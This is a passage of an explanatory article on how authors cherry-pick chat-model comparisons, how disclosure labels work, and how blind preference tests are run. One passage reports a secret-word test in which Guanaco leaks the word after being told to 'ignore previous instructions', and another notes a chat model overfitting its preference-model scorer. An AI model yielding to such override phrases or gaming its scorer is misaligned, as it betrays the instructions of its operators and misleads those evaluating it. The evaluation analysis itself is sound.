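Authors can also choose a pair for its contrast. Suppose two identical models, A and B, each answer a prompt ten times, and the author pairs their responses in order. The pair most favourable to A will have a gap of 2.2 standard deviations on average. If the author can pair any response from A with any from B, the most favourable pair is A's best against B's worst, and the average gap grows to 3.1 standard deviations. At least one pair will favour A unless all ten of B's responses beat all ten of A's, which has a 1 in 184,756 chance of happening.

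The author may only want a clear illustration of a difference they believe is real. For example, someone who thinks a new model is warmer will look for a pair that makes the contrast easy to see. They can end up choosing the same pair as someone who is deliberately trying to mislead.

### Setting up the rival

A model can also look better because its rival had worse instructions or settings. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) includes this in a half-joking list of bad practices. In its example, a researcher searches for the best settings for a new method but leaves competing methods on their defaults.

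Chan's July 2024 article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from a launch page. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, compared with 86.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, but had taken its rivals' scores from tests without it. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the chain-of-thought prompting but did not make clear that the other models had been tested without it.

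Using the same prompt for every model can also be unfair. Chan notes that chain-of-thought prompting usually helps but often lowered the scores of PaLM, an earlier Google model.

The effect on a displayed response can be much larger than a point or two. In Haase and colleagues' experiment, Grok scored 0.51 points below Gemini for originality when both had the plain prompt. An author who gave Grok the "most creative person" prompt and Gemini the plain one would instead show Grok ahead by 0.36 points. More samples would only make this false result look more certain, because it would come from the difference in prompts rather than from chance.

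Developers can cause this kind of imbalance through ordinary work. They spend months learning which instructions suit their own model, then try those instructions once on a competitor's. They may also compare against an old version of the competitor's model. Anthropic's launch page for Claude 3 Opus used OpenAI's published scores for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. Chan thinks using the published figures was reasonable, and found Claude 3 slightly better in his own use. He also points out that outsiders can't easily tell how well a competitor's model performs, especially when the company updates it quietly.

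### Which comparisons people see

Selection can bias published comparisons even when no reviewer cherry-picks. Suppose that 20 reviewers each compare two identical models, A and B, on three prompts, with no ties. Each reviewer has a one in eight chance of seeing A win all three, so the chance that at least one reviewer gets this result is 93%. The chance is the same for B. If reviewers write about only the clean sweeps, readers will probably see confident reviews that contradict each other.

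Companies can also choose which benchmarks to report. GPT-4o's launch page included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the other four. Developers can also test several variants of a model on a public leaderboard and publish only the best one's score.

### Lemon-picking

Lemon-picking is choosing examples because they show a model at its worst. The calculations are the same as for cherry-picking, with the direction reversed. The worst of ten responses is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and it loses to a single response from an identical model 10 times out of 11. A fan and a critic could each run the same model ten times, and the fan's best response would be about three standard deviations above the critic's worst on average.

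Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 5% of prompts. A failure on one random prompt favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1. If someone tried 1,000 prompts and published one failure, that failure barely favours either rate, because even a model with a 1% failure rate would have a more than 99.99% chance of failing at least once. The published failure still proves that the model can fail, which may be all a safety tester needs to know.

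Bad replies appear on social media even when nobody is looking for them. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users sent one message a week and one reply in a million was absurd, there would be about 1,000 absurd replies a week. People share those replies because they are funny or alarming, and rarely share ordinary ones.

### Correcting for selection

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the observed one if there is no real improvement. Researchers often treat a p-value below 5% as significant, but this threshold is unreliable when an author chooses which results to report. If a new method is no better than the old one and an author tests both on 20 data sets, there is a 64% chance that at least one data set will show an improvement with a p-value below 5%.

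*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) shows that requiring authors to publish more results does not solve cherry-picking if they can still leave out more than half. If the improvements on 20 data sets follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and the author publishes the top five, those five will average about 1.21 standard deviations. An average of only 0.74 is enough to reach significance in an ordinary test on five results.

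Their correction compares the published results with the best that chance could have offered. If the author chose *k* results from *N* and their average is *v̄* standard deviations, the corrected p-value is

$$p = \Pr\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{(i)} \ge \bar{v}\right)$$

where *x₍ᵢ₎* is the *i*-th largest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. In words, it is the probability that the top *k* results would look this good if the method made no difference.

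If models A and B are equally good, A has a 12.5% chance of winning three out of three unselected prompts, but a 99.98% chance of winning at least three out of 20. Correcting for selection therefore requires knowing how many prompts the author tried. If the author also chose between responses or settings, the reader needs to know about those attempts too, including any informal ones the author has forgotten.

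The corrected test also makes it harder for honest authors to show a real improvement. If someone tests 30 data sets and publishes ten at random, the test will miss a real improvement of up to 0.46 standard deviations at least half the time, because it corrects as if the ten were the best of the 30.

Komiyama and Maehara prefer to have someone else check the claim on new data. They tested this with two standard algorithms on 66 data sets. Gradient-boosted trees did better than logistic regression on average, but choosing only the five data sets that most favoured logistic regression made it appear better, with a p-value of 0.003. They then simulated an inspector who drew five data sets at random and compared the results with the published ones. The inspector detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

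Checking a comparison with new samples suits chat models well because the inspector doesn't need to know how many attempts the author made. Running the displayed prompts again will expose lucky responses but not prompts that the author chose because they favour one model, so the inspector also needs new prompts from the same population. Three new pairs would rarely be enough to draw a conclusion, because the worse model often wins a fair pair.

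*Phantom Evidence* (2026) proposes measuring how often a selection process produces false results by running the whole process, including the selection step, on independent data where the claim is false. For a side-by-side comparison, a colleague could take two sets of responses from one model, label them A and B, and ask the author to find three examples where A looks better. If the author usually succeeds, the three examples on the real launch page are weak evidence. Checking only how often a random pair favours A would underestimate the problem, because it leaves out the author's choice.

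Authors can also avoid choosing the responses themselves. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) drew its text samples at random from a fixed bank of 1,024 outputs for each model, without inspecting or filtering them, and left in stray formatting symbols. With chat models, authors would also need to fix the prompts and settings before seeing any responses.

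## What disclosure labels say and how readers use them

To correct for selection, a reader must know how many prompts and responses an author tried, and usually only the author knows. A disclosure label is an author's statement of how they chose the displayed examples. Some labels are a word or two in a caption, while others describe a procedure that another researcher could repeat. Most of the labels below date from 2019 to 2023 and come from work on now-obsolete models, but they still show what kinds of selection an author can admit or rule out.

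### Authors who admit to choosing

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the page that introduced GPT-2, included several long passages written by the model. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had hand-chosen them and was "thus engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", but believed they were "not too unrepresentative of the sampling process". In the main text, OpenAI said that it took a few tries to get a good sample, and that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus.

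OpenAI's researchers also said that the most famous passage, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, was chosen from ten samples. That number is more useful than the footnote. A model that writes something reasonable half the time will produce at least one reasonable sample in ten tries 99.9% of the time, so one good story out of ten is not surprising. The "meta" in the footnote seems to refer to a second choice about which prompts to feature, and OpenAI gave no number for that.

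Elsewhere, the researchers used a stronger label, "non-cherry-picked". They had the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2 continue random documents that the model had not seen, and printed the two continuations side by side. Nobody had chosen the prompts or the responses to suit a conclusion. The results were less impressive than the unicorn story. In one, the largest version described an army captain who was born "in 1829 during the Revolution" and joined the army in 1836, when he would have been about seven. For a blog post about a chocolate cake, the researchers printed six continuations of the same text, which gave readers some idea of how much the outputs varied.

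*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) introduces Facebook's BlenderBot with a sample conversation captioned "This example was cherry picked." Later, it includes six "cherry-picked crowdworker examples", in which the model talked to people hired online, and two "cherry-picked author examples", in which the model talked to one of the researchers. The distinction is useful because a researcher may know which subjects the model handles well.

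The label "cherry-picked" means that a conversation shouldn't be treated as typical, but it doesn't show readers what a typical one looks like. Roller and colleagues went further by printing selected failures and releasing their logs of conversations with crowdworkers, 100 per model. In its logs, one BlenderBot model used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, compared with six times in the same amount of human conversation. It used "Lot of fun" 39 times, and the humans never used it. Readers couldn't detect this repetition from one conversation, even one drawn at random, because they would see only a friendly question about pets.

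Roller and colleagues noticed that in both their cherry-picked conversations and their bad examples, the model tended to claim the same pets and favourite bands as the person it was talking to. A fault that appears even in examples chosen to look good is probably common.

### A random label that may not mean random

In *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* (2020), Shuster, Smith and colleagues extended BlenderBot to talk about pictures and used three labels for example conversations. The "cherry picked" conversation was a charming one about taking a teddy bear for a ride on a motorcycle. In the "randomly picked" ones, the model was mostly fluent but contradicted itself about whether it had any pets. The "lemon-picked" ones showed the model at its worst. It mistook a roller coaster for a building, and after the researcher called it a coaster, the model placed it in downtown Los Angeles.

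Showing all three kinds gives a much better picture than showing only the first. However, the paper's text describes all three sets as "handpicked", which contradicts the "randomly picked" label. The researchers may have drawn the middle set at random and then described it loosely. Or they may have used "randomly" to mean "without much thought", in which case someone could have passed over an embarrassing conversation without noticing that they were selecting.

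A random draw in the statistical sense requires a fixed list of candidates and a rule for picking from it, such as a random number generator. Shuster and colleagues reported neither the number of conversations in the pool nor how they drew from it. A researcher also wrote the human half of every conversation in the three sets, so even a proper random draw would show only how the model behaves with someone who helped to build it.

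Readers can likewise learn from the lemon label that the roller coaster mistake isn't typical, but not whether the model misreads one picture in five or one in 500.

### Chosen prompts with unchosen outputs

In the captions for its 2022 comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3, OpenAI wrote that the prompts were "cherry-picked to illustrate certain behaviors" but that the outputs "are not cherry-picked". OpenAI chose one set of prompts to show InstructGPT's mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered several theories. OpenAI also warned that the examples understated GPT-3's ability to answer questions, because the prompts did not set it up to do so.

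The label rules out rerunning a prompt until a good response appears. It doesn't give the number of prompts OpenAI tried or specify whether OpenAI chose the ones it showed before or after seeing the outputs. Choosing a prompt after seeing its output also selects the output.

Suppose an author writes 20 prompts and runs two models once on each. The new model always answers, and the old one answers each prompt half the time, so it will fail on about ten. If the author prints three of those failures beside the new model's answers, the author can sincerely say that the outputs are not cherry-picked, because no prompt was rerun. Readers will see the old model fail three times out of three, although it would probably answer one or two of those prompts on a second run. OpenAI guarded against this misreading in one case, the question about computer code, by reporting that GPT-3 answers it about half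 the time.

A better label would say that the author fixed the prompts first, ran each model once on each, and printed the results. An author who wants to illustrate a particular behaviour can still follow this procedure by choosing prompts that should bring it out and printing whatever the models return.

### Anthropic's median of 17

In 2022 Anthropic published sample replies from an early chat model trained to be helpful and harmless. Its researchers wrote that readers can't easily tell how far an author has cherry-picked such samples, and they used a fixed procedure to reduce the problem. For each prompt, the chat model wrote 17 responses, and a preference model, trained to predict which responses people will prefer, ranked them by score. The researchers published the middle-ranked response, hoping to give readers an "(arguably) unbiased sense" of the chat model's behaviour.

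The procedure stops an author from rerunning a prompt until the model does well. It seems to have worked, because the published list includes answers that a company choosing its own examples would be unlikely to print. When asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the model recommended oregano and clove. When a user asked what to do if they didn't want to live anymore, the model replied that it didn't understand the question.

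It also removes much of the luck. If the preference model ranks responses exactly as a reader would, the middle-ranked response of 17 will fall between the 28th and 72nd percentiles of the model's responses about 95% of the time. In the earlier example of two models half a standard deviation apart, the worse model won 36% of fair single pairs. If each model's response were the middle-ranked of 17, the worse model would win about 12%.

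The middle response is steadier, but it can hide failures because it leaves out the extremes by design. Suppose the model gives a bad reply to some prompt 30% of the time, and the preference model always ranks bad replies below good ones. A bad reply will be the median only if at least nine of the 17 are bad, which happens about 4% of the time. If the model fails 10% of the time, the chance is about one in 90,000, whereas a single random response would show the failure one time in ten.

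The median can also exaggerate the difference between two models. In the failed-test example from the first section, model A gave a warm reply 60% of the time and model B 40% of the time, and judges always preferred warmth. The median of 17 replies is usually the more common kind, so A's printed reply would be warm 80% of the time and B's only 20%. Counting ties as half, A would win 80% of the printed comparisons, although its real win rate is 60%.

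| Result on the failed-test prompt | One random response each | Middle of 17 each |
|---|---|---|
| A warm, B a list of advice | 36% | 64% |
| Both the same kind | 48% | 32% |
| A a list of advice, B warm | 16% | 4% |
| A's win rate | 60% | 80% |

The median-ranked response is a good guide to what a model usually does on a prompt, but a poor guide to how often its replies will beat another model's. Printing a low-ranked and a high-ranked response as well would show the spread. With 17 ranked responses, an author could print the third, ninth and fifteenth.

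The ranking also depends on which kinds of replies the preference model scores highly. Anthropic had trained the chat model to score well with this kind of preference model. The preference model typically gave the chat model's replies higher scores than replies by professional writers, but human crowdworkers preferred the models' replies only slightly. Anthropic thought that the higher scores might largely reflect overfitting, meaning that the chat model had learned to raise its score in ways that people don't care about.

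If the scorer's taste differs from the reader's, the printed response is closer to a random draw than it looks. Suppose their ratings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. Over many prompts, the reader will still rate the middle response as average, so the procedure doesn't make the model look better than it is. But the standard deviation of its quality, as the reader rates it, will be 0.88 times that of a single random response, compared with 0.30 times if the ratings agreed completely. In the example with a gap of half a standard deviation, the worse model would now win 34% of pairs, barely less than the original 36%.

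The procedure does not affect which prompts are chosen. Anthropic took many of them from other groups' published work, which limited its freedom to write easy ones. But for the handful of sensitive questions in the paper's main text, the researchers said they chose examples to illustrate how the model sometimes avoids a subject and sometimes engages with it. In the longer list they printed the median *non-empty* response, because the model occasionally ended the conversation without writing anything. Readers of that list cannot tell how often this happened.

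### Searching for cherries and lemons

The 2023 paper "QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" describes some strengths and weaknesses of Guanaco, a chat model made with QLoRA, a method for adapting large language models with less memory. The researchers read Guanaco's answers to two sets of test questions and looked for patterns. When they noticed one, they wrote a prompt designed to bring it out where it would be wrong. For example, if the model tended to give long-winded answers, they might tell it to answer yes or no without explanation. They called the prompt a "lemon" if the model failed and a "cherry" if it didn't, and they printed both kinds.

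In one test, they told Guanaco that the secret word was "banana" and that it must never reveal it. It refused when a user asked for the word directly. When the user said that they were playing a game in which the goal was to ignore previous instructions, it gave the word away. In another, it said that 1833 was prime and then gave a factorisation anyway. (1833 is 3 × 13 × 47.)

BlenderBot's "cherry" examples were conversations that the researchers considered successful, while Guanaco's were attacks that the model withstood. A reader who applied BlenderBot's meaning to Guanaco's examples would underrate them, because surviving a deliberate attempt to cause a failure is harder than looking good in a chosen conversation.

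The label makes clear that the researchers searched adversarially and wanted to include failures among their examples. It doesn't give the number of prompts they wrote for each lemon or cherry, so readers can't infer the failure rate from the mix of examples. The researchers called their search "by no means comprehensive" and acknowledged that a model can give many different responses to one prompt. They relied on samples they hoped were representative.

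### Drawing from a fixed bank

*Hacking Generative Perplexity*, in a version dated 22 October 2026, draws its examples at random from fixed banks of 1,024 outputs. Most of the printed samples have a number beside them that gives their place in the bank, such as 445 for one from a model called Plaid. The scores in the paper's tables come from the same banks, so the examples are among the outputs that were tested. Readers usually can't tell whether this is true of the examples on a launch page.

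The paper's models write text without a prompt, so its authors had no prompts to choose. A company comparing chat models would have to draw the prompts at random, as well as the outputs.

A small random draw can still miss a rare fault. The longer texts were also cut to their openings to save space. This treats every model the same way, but readers can't see when a text starts well and then gets much worse.

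| Label | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019): hand-chosen, "meta-cherry-picking", ten tries for the unicorn story | That the passages are typical | How many prompts the authors considered |
| GPT-2 (2019): random documents, "non-cherry-picked" continuations | Choosing prompts or responses to suit a conclusion | How different another draw would be |
| Roller and colleagues (2020): "cherry-picked" crowdworker and author examples | That the conversations are typical | What a typical conversation looks like, except through the logs |
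| Shuster and colleagues (2020): "randomly picked" | Deliberate choice, if the word is meant literally | The pool and the method of drawing |
| Shuster and colleagues (2020): "lemon-picked" | That the failures are typical | How often the model fails |
| InstructGPT (2022): prompts cherry-picked, outputs not | Rerunning a prompt for a better output | How many prompts OpenAI tried, and whether it saw the outputs first |
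| Anthropic (2022): median of 17 | Choosing a lucky response | The choice of prompts, the scorer's taste and the spread |
| Guanaco (2023): "cherries" and "lemons" | Hiding all the failures | How many attempts each example took |
| *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026): random draw from 1,024 outputs | Choosing by hand | Faults that a small draw misses |

### Checking whether a label is true

Readers usually have to take a label on trust. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this problem in another area of AI, counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed an automated decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved their loan if they had earned £3,000 more. A decision often has many true explanations, so the bank can show whichever one suits it.

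The paper concludes that an outsider who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. Sharing the code lets an outsider confirm that it produces the reported result, but the authors may have tried other settings or methods and left them out. In the paper's experiments, changing the procedure for generating explanations made more difference than changing the random seed, so an author could cherry-pick between methods even if each method gave the same result every time.

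Chat comparisons have the same weakness, since rerunning the displayed prompts can't reveal prompts the author tried and dropped. A label is easier to check when the author releases the material behind it, as Roller and colleagues did with their logs. OpenAI later released about 250,000 GPT-2 samples for each combination of model and settings, so anyone could compare the showcase passages with the model's ordinary output. Outsiders still have to trust that the release is complete.

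### Comparisons with no label

The GPT-4.5 launch pair had no disclosure label. The headings and comments around the pairs on OpenAI's 2026 launch pages only highlight what readers should admire, though they are easy to mistake for information about the evidence. They don't show whether a response was a first attempt or the best of 50.

A company could provide a real label with little effort. If OpenAI had used Anthropic's 2022 procedure for the four pairs on the GPT-5.3 page, it would have needed 136 responses. It would have taken even less work to say in one sentence that the company had chosen the prompts to illustrate improvements and had run each model once.

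A disclosure label can help even readers who know that a launch page is an advertisement, because they don't know how selective the company was in choosing its examples. A pair from prompts fixed in advance looks the same as a pair picked from hundreds, so a reader who discounts both equally will be wrong about at least one. Psychologists have also found that people often don't discount selected examples.

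### Whether labels change what readers conclude

A label such as "randomly picked" can be true and still leave readers too confident. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked people at two professional meetings of psychologists to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result. The respondents then estimated the probability that the result for ten more people would be significant on its own. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only nine of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40% and 60%.

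Tversky and Kahneman surveyed people who were familiar with statistics and had no reason to suspect selection. They concluded that people expect even a small random sample to resemble the population it came from. Readers with the same intuition would take one unselected pair of replies as representative of both models. A "not cherry-picked" label might make this mistake more likely, because it removes the most obvious reason for doubt.

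Telling people that an example is unusual may not help much either. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett had people read a vivid article about a woman who had been on welfare for many years. The researchers told some readers that her long stay was typical and others that it was far from typical. Both groups came away with less favourable views of welfare recipients in general than people who had not read the article. In a second experiment, people watched an interview with a man they believed was a prison guard, who came across as either humane or cruel. The interview influenced their opinions of prison guards in general, even when the researchers had told them he was not typical.

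These experiments are the closest match to a "cherry-picked" or "lemon-picked" label, and they suggest that readers can understand the label and still be swayed by the example. But they involved social attitudes, and people may reason differently when choosing software they can try themselves.

Koehler and Mercer found a more hopeful result in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (2009). Companies that run many funds tend to advertise their best performers. In experiments, investors responded to the advertised returns as if the company had not selected them, but their responses changed dramatically when the researchers made the selection process transparent.

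This situation is more like a launch page than the welfare article is, because a company with many results shows the few that make it look good. The two findings are compatible if people find it easier to use information about how someone selected an example than a bare statement that the example is unusual. If so, the label "we tried 20 prompts and show three" would protect readers better than "cherry-picked". It would also give careful readers the number they need for the calculations in the previous section.

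### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of an economic theory that explains what readers should infer from a missing label. It assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods, can prove it at no cost, and can stay silent but cannot lie. The sellers with the best goods will disclose their quality, because buyers would otherwise assume the goods were average. Buyers will then infer that a silent seller's goods are below the best, so the next-best sellers have a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers should assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

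In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. Another player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

If all the senders stayed silent, receivers should guess 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or 5 would do better by revealing it. The numbers still hidden would then average 2, so senders with a 3 should reveal it too. That would bring the average down to 1.5, so senders with a 2 should do the same. Only senders with a 1 would then have no reason to reveal it, so receivers should treat silence as a 1.

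In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and receivers guessed too high when they were told nothing. The senders who withheld the most tended to be those who expected receivers to guess too high, and they were right on average. Receivers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after every round. Readers of launch pages rarely get such feedback, because nobody later tells them how many responses the company discarded.

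Film studios seem to benefit from the same mistake. They sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, which ought to make audiences suspicious. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), studied 1,303 films released in the United States between 2000 and 2009. They estimated that withholding a film from critics raised its domestic box office revenue by 10% to 30%, compared with films of similar quality that critics had seen in advance.

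The theory can also fail when readers are rational, because some authors don't know what they would have to disclose. An author who tried prompts casually over several weeks may not know how many they tried. Suppose that half the senders in the number game never learn their number, and that receivers know this. If senders with a 1 or 2 also stay silent, receivers' best guess at a silent sender's number is about 2.6. A sender with a 2 therefore gains by staying silent, while one with a 3 still does better to reveal it. Similarly, an author who knows that a comparison is heavily selected can leave it unlabelled and benefit from readers' assumption that many unlabelled comparisons are just careless.

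The theory's rule against lying also doesn't hold for labels. In the experiment, a sender whose number was 2 could not claim to have a 5, but an author can label any example "not cherry-picked", and readers can seldom check. Authors can also choose vague words. An author who used the third conversation because it seemed fine might describe it as "randomly picked", which sounds better.

If readers don't discount unlabeled examples, honest labels can put authors at a disadvantage. Readers may discount an example labeled "best of ten" but not a competitor's example that was chosen the same way and left unlabeled. A conference or journal rule requiring a label on every displayed example would remove this disadvantage, because omitting the label would then break the rule. The rule would work best if it required facts, such as the number of prompts and the number of runs, rather than adjectives.

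No published experiment appears to have tested disclosure labels on readers of chat-model comparisons. A simple test would be to show the same pair of replies to several groups, with no label for one group and "cherry-picked", "median of 17" or "three of 20 prompts" for the others. Each reader would estimate how often the winning model would win on new prompts, and researchers could compare those estimates with the measured win rate.

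## Blind human preference tests

A blind preference test measures how often people prefer one model to the other, which even a good disclosure label doesn't show. Judges choose between responses without knowing which model wrote each one, because they may rate a response more favorably if they know it came from the newer or more expensive model.

### Running a test

Suppose a university wants to know which of two chat models its statistics students would prefer. The tester first chooses a prompt population, such as every question students sent to the university's help service last year, then draws prompts from it with a random number generator. Writing new prompts would be quicker, but the results would then depend on the tester's idea of what students ask.

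The tester sends each prompt once to each model, using the system prompt and settings that students would get, and keeps every result, including refusals and error messages. One response from each model is enough because repeating a prompt reduces only the effect of random variation in the responses, while adding a new prompt also reduces the effect of which prompts happened to be chosen.

Removing the models' names doesn't always stop judges from identifying them. A reply may mention the company that made the model, and the model's speed can also identify it. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Willison asked it for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle and waited 112 seconds for the full response (*Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, 2025). Judges watching replies appear live would soon have learned to recognise the model by that delay. The tester should wait until both replies are complete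 and then show them together.

The software should put each model on the left for a random half of the prompts, because some judges favour a response for its position. If 10% of votes always go to the left-hand response and model A wins 60% of the rest, A will score 64% when it is always on the left and 59% when sides are random. Randomising stops the bias from helping either model, although the bias still pulls the result slightly towards 50%.

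Judges also need a question, such as "Which answer would help you more?", and a way to say that neither is better. The tester has to decide in advance how to count ties. In the earlier example of the failed-test prompt, model A won 36% of comparisons, lost 16% and tied 48%. Its win rate is 60% if each tie counts as half a win and 69% if ties are dropped. The tester could also report that judges preferred A only 36% of the time, and all three figures would be accurate.

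Testers should also fix the number of prompts in advance. A tester who checks for a significant result ten times, at equal intervals through the planned comparisons, and stops as soon as one appears has about a 19% chance of declaring a winner between two equally good models. With a single check at the end, the chance is 5%.

### Intervals and sample size

If there are no ties and model A wins a share *p̂* of *n* independent comparisons, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its win rate is

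$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one. Intervals calculated this way contain the true win rate in about 95% of tests.

If A wins 60 of 100 prompts, the formula gives 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, or roughly 50% to 70%. A might be barely better than B or might win more than twice as often as it loses. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts.

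When ties count as half a win, the tester should replace √(*p̂*(1−*p̂*)) with the standard deviation of the scores, which is smaller. In the failed-test example, the standard deviation was about 0.35, so 100 comparisons would give an interval of about 7 points either way.

Before starting, a tester can work out how many comparisons are needed to detect a given lead. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the lead is real. For a true win rate *p*, the required number is about

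$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True win rate | Comparisons needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 75% | 30 |

The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of the lead. A company that improves its model slightly every few months may therefore need thousands of comparisons to show that people notice each improvement.

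These comparisons have to be independent. Ten votes on the same pair of replies are not independent, because if one reply contains an obvious mistake, most of the judges will probably vote against it. When each pair gets *k* votes and the correlation between two votes on the same pair is ρ, the effective number of independent votes is the total divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. With ten votes on each of 78 pairs and a correlation of 0.2, the 780 votes are equivalent to about 280 independent votes. A tester who can collect 780 votes and only wants the average win rate should collect one vote on each of 780 prompts.

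### Many voters, five prompts

The launch page that showed GPT-4.5's sympathetic reply about a failed test also had a chart of human preferences. According to OpenAI, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three groups, which DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* labels creative, professional and everyday. The chart is much better evidence about the two models than the pair of replies, and it suggests a smaller advantage for GPT-4.5, which testers did not prefer on 43% of everyday queries.

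OpenAI didn't report the number of queries, a confidence interval or how it handled ties. If there were 100 creative queries, the 95% interval around the 56.8% win rate would run from 47% to 67%, so the older model could be the better one. With 1,000 queries, it would run from 54% to 60%. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz wrote that the win rates were "not actually that high" and wondered what a button for "about the same" would have shown.

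Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, ran a different kind of test on X when the model came out. He posted two responses to each of five prompts and asked people to vote. In a post quoted in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*, he said he would reveal the models' identities after eight hours. *GPT-4.5* (2025), an article on Investing.com, lists the results:

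| Prompt | Voters who preferred GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4, which replies | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticising OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and mythology | 35% |
| A poem from the viewpoint of a retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

The older model won four of the five, but the reports disagree about which model it was. Karpathy's post about the results, quoted in the review *GPT4.5*, calls the comparison a "GPT4 vs. GPT4.5 poll", and the Investing.com article also names GPT-4. Willison names GPT-4o, the model in OpenAI's chart. If the opponent was GPT-4, the poll and the chart compared GPT-4.5 with different models.

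A poll with many voters can precisely measure which response in each pair its audience prefers. With 1,000 voters, the margin of error on each pair would be about three percentage points, so it would be nearly certain that most people in that audience preferred the older model's poem. But even a million voters would be judging the same ten responses to the same five prompts, which Karpathy picked himself.

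Suppose that each prompt has an independent 60% chance of going to the new model. The probability that it wins one or none of the five is

$$0.4^5 + 5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^4 \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%, however many people vote. A 9% chance is low enough to make a reader wonder about OpenAI's figures, but far too high to refute them.

The calculation assumes that the new model would win the majority vote on 60% of prompts, which differs from a 60% win rate among individual votes. GPT-4.5 would almost certainly win all five polls if 60% of people preferred its reply on every prompt, but it could easily lose several if the split varied from prompt to prompt. The win rate alone doesn't show which is true.

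The vote shares are slightly more informative than the count of wins. GPT-4.5's average share was 41%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points between prompts. If the five prompts are treated as a random draw, the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 52%, which includes an even split but not the 56.8% that OpenAI measured on creative queries. The interval is unreliable because it is based on only five numbers, but the gap between the two results may come from more than an unlucky choice of prompts. The judges were Karpathy's followers rather than OpenAI's testers, and most of his prompts asked for comedy or whimsy.

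Karpathy was surprised and thought GPT-4.5's writing was better in subtle ways. Mowshowitz agreed with the voters on all but one prompt, but said that in three of his choices both responses were bad and he was picking the less awful one. Such votes count the same as votes for a brilliant response.

Results from a much larger set of prompts soon showed the opposite preference. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* lists creative writing among those categories.

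### Judging whole conversations

Most blind tests compare single replies, so they can miss faults that appear only over several turns. In 2019 Li, Weston and Roller published ACUTE-Eval, a method that compares complete conversations. People chat with each model. A judge then reads a conversation with each model side by side, considers only the models' replies, and answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Reading whole conversations lets the judge notice when a model contradicts one of its replies from five turns earlier. Asking for a choice instead of a score also avoids the problem that one judge may give four out of five where another would give three.

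Roller and colleagues used ACUTE-Eval in 2020 to compare BlenderBot with Meena, a Google chatbot that outsiders couldn't use. They took Meena's conversations from logs Google had published and collected BlenderBot's in a similar format. Judges found BlenderBot more engaging by 75% to 25%. However, the two models had talked to different people, and a lively partner can make a chatbot seem livelier.

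BlenderBot also came close to matching humans, with judges preferring its conversations to those between two people 49% of the time. Roller and colleagues warned that this result overstated the model's ability. The conversations were small talk between strangers and lasted only about 14 turns, which gave the model few chances to forget what its partner had said or run out of things to say.

### Arena and the Bradley-Terry model

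The best-known blind preference test is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models, and vote for one or for a tie. Arena began as an academic project, but by June 2026 its paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

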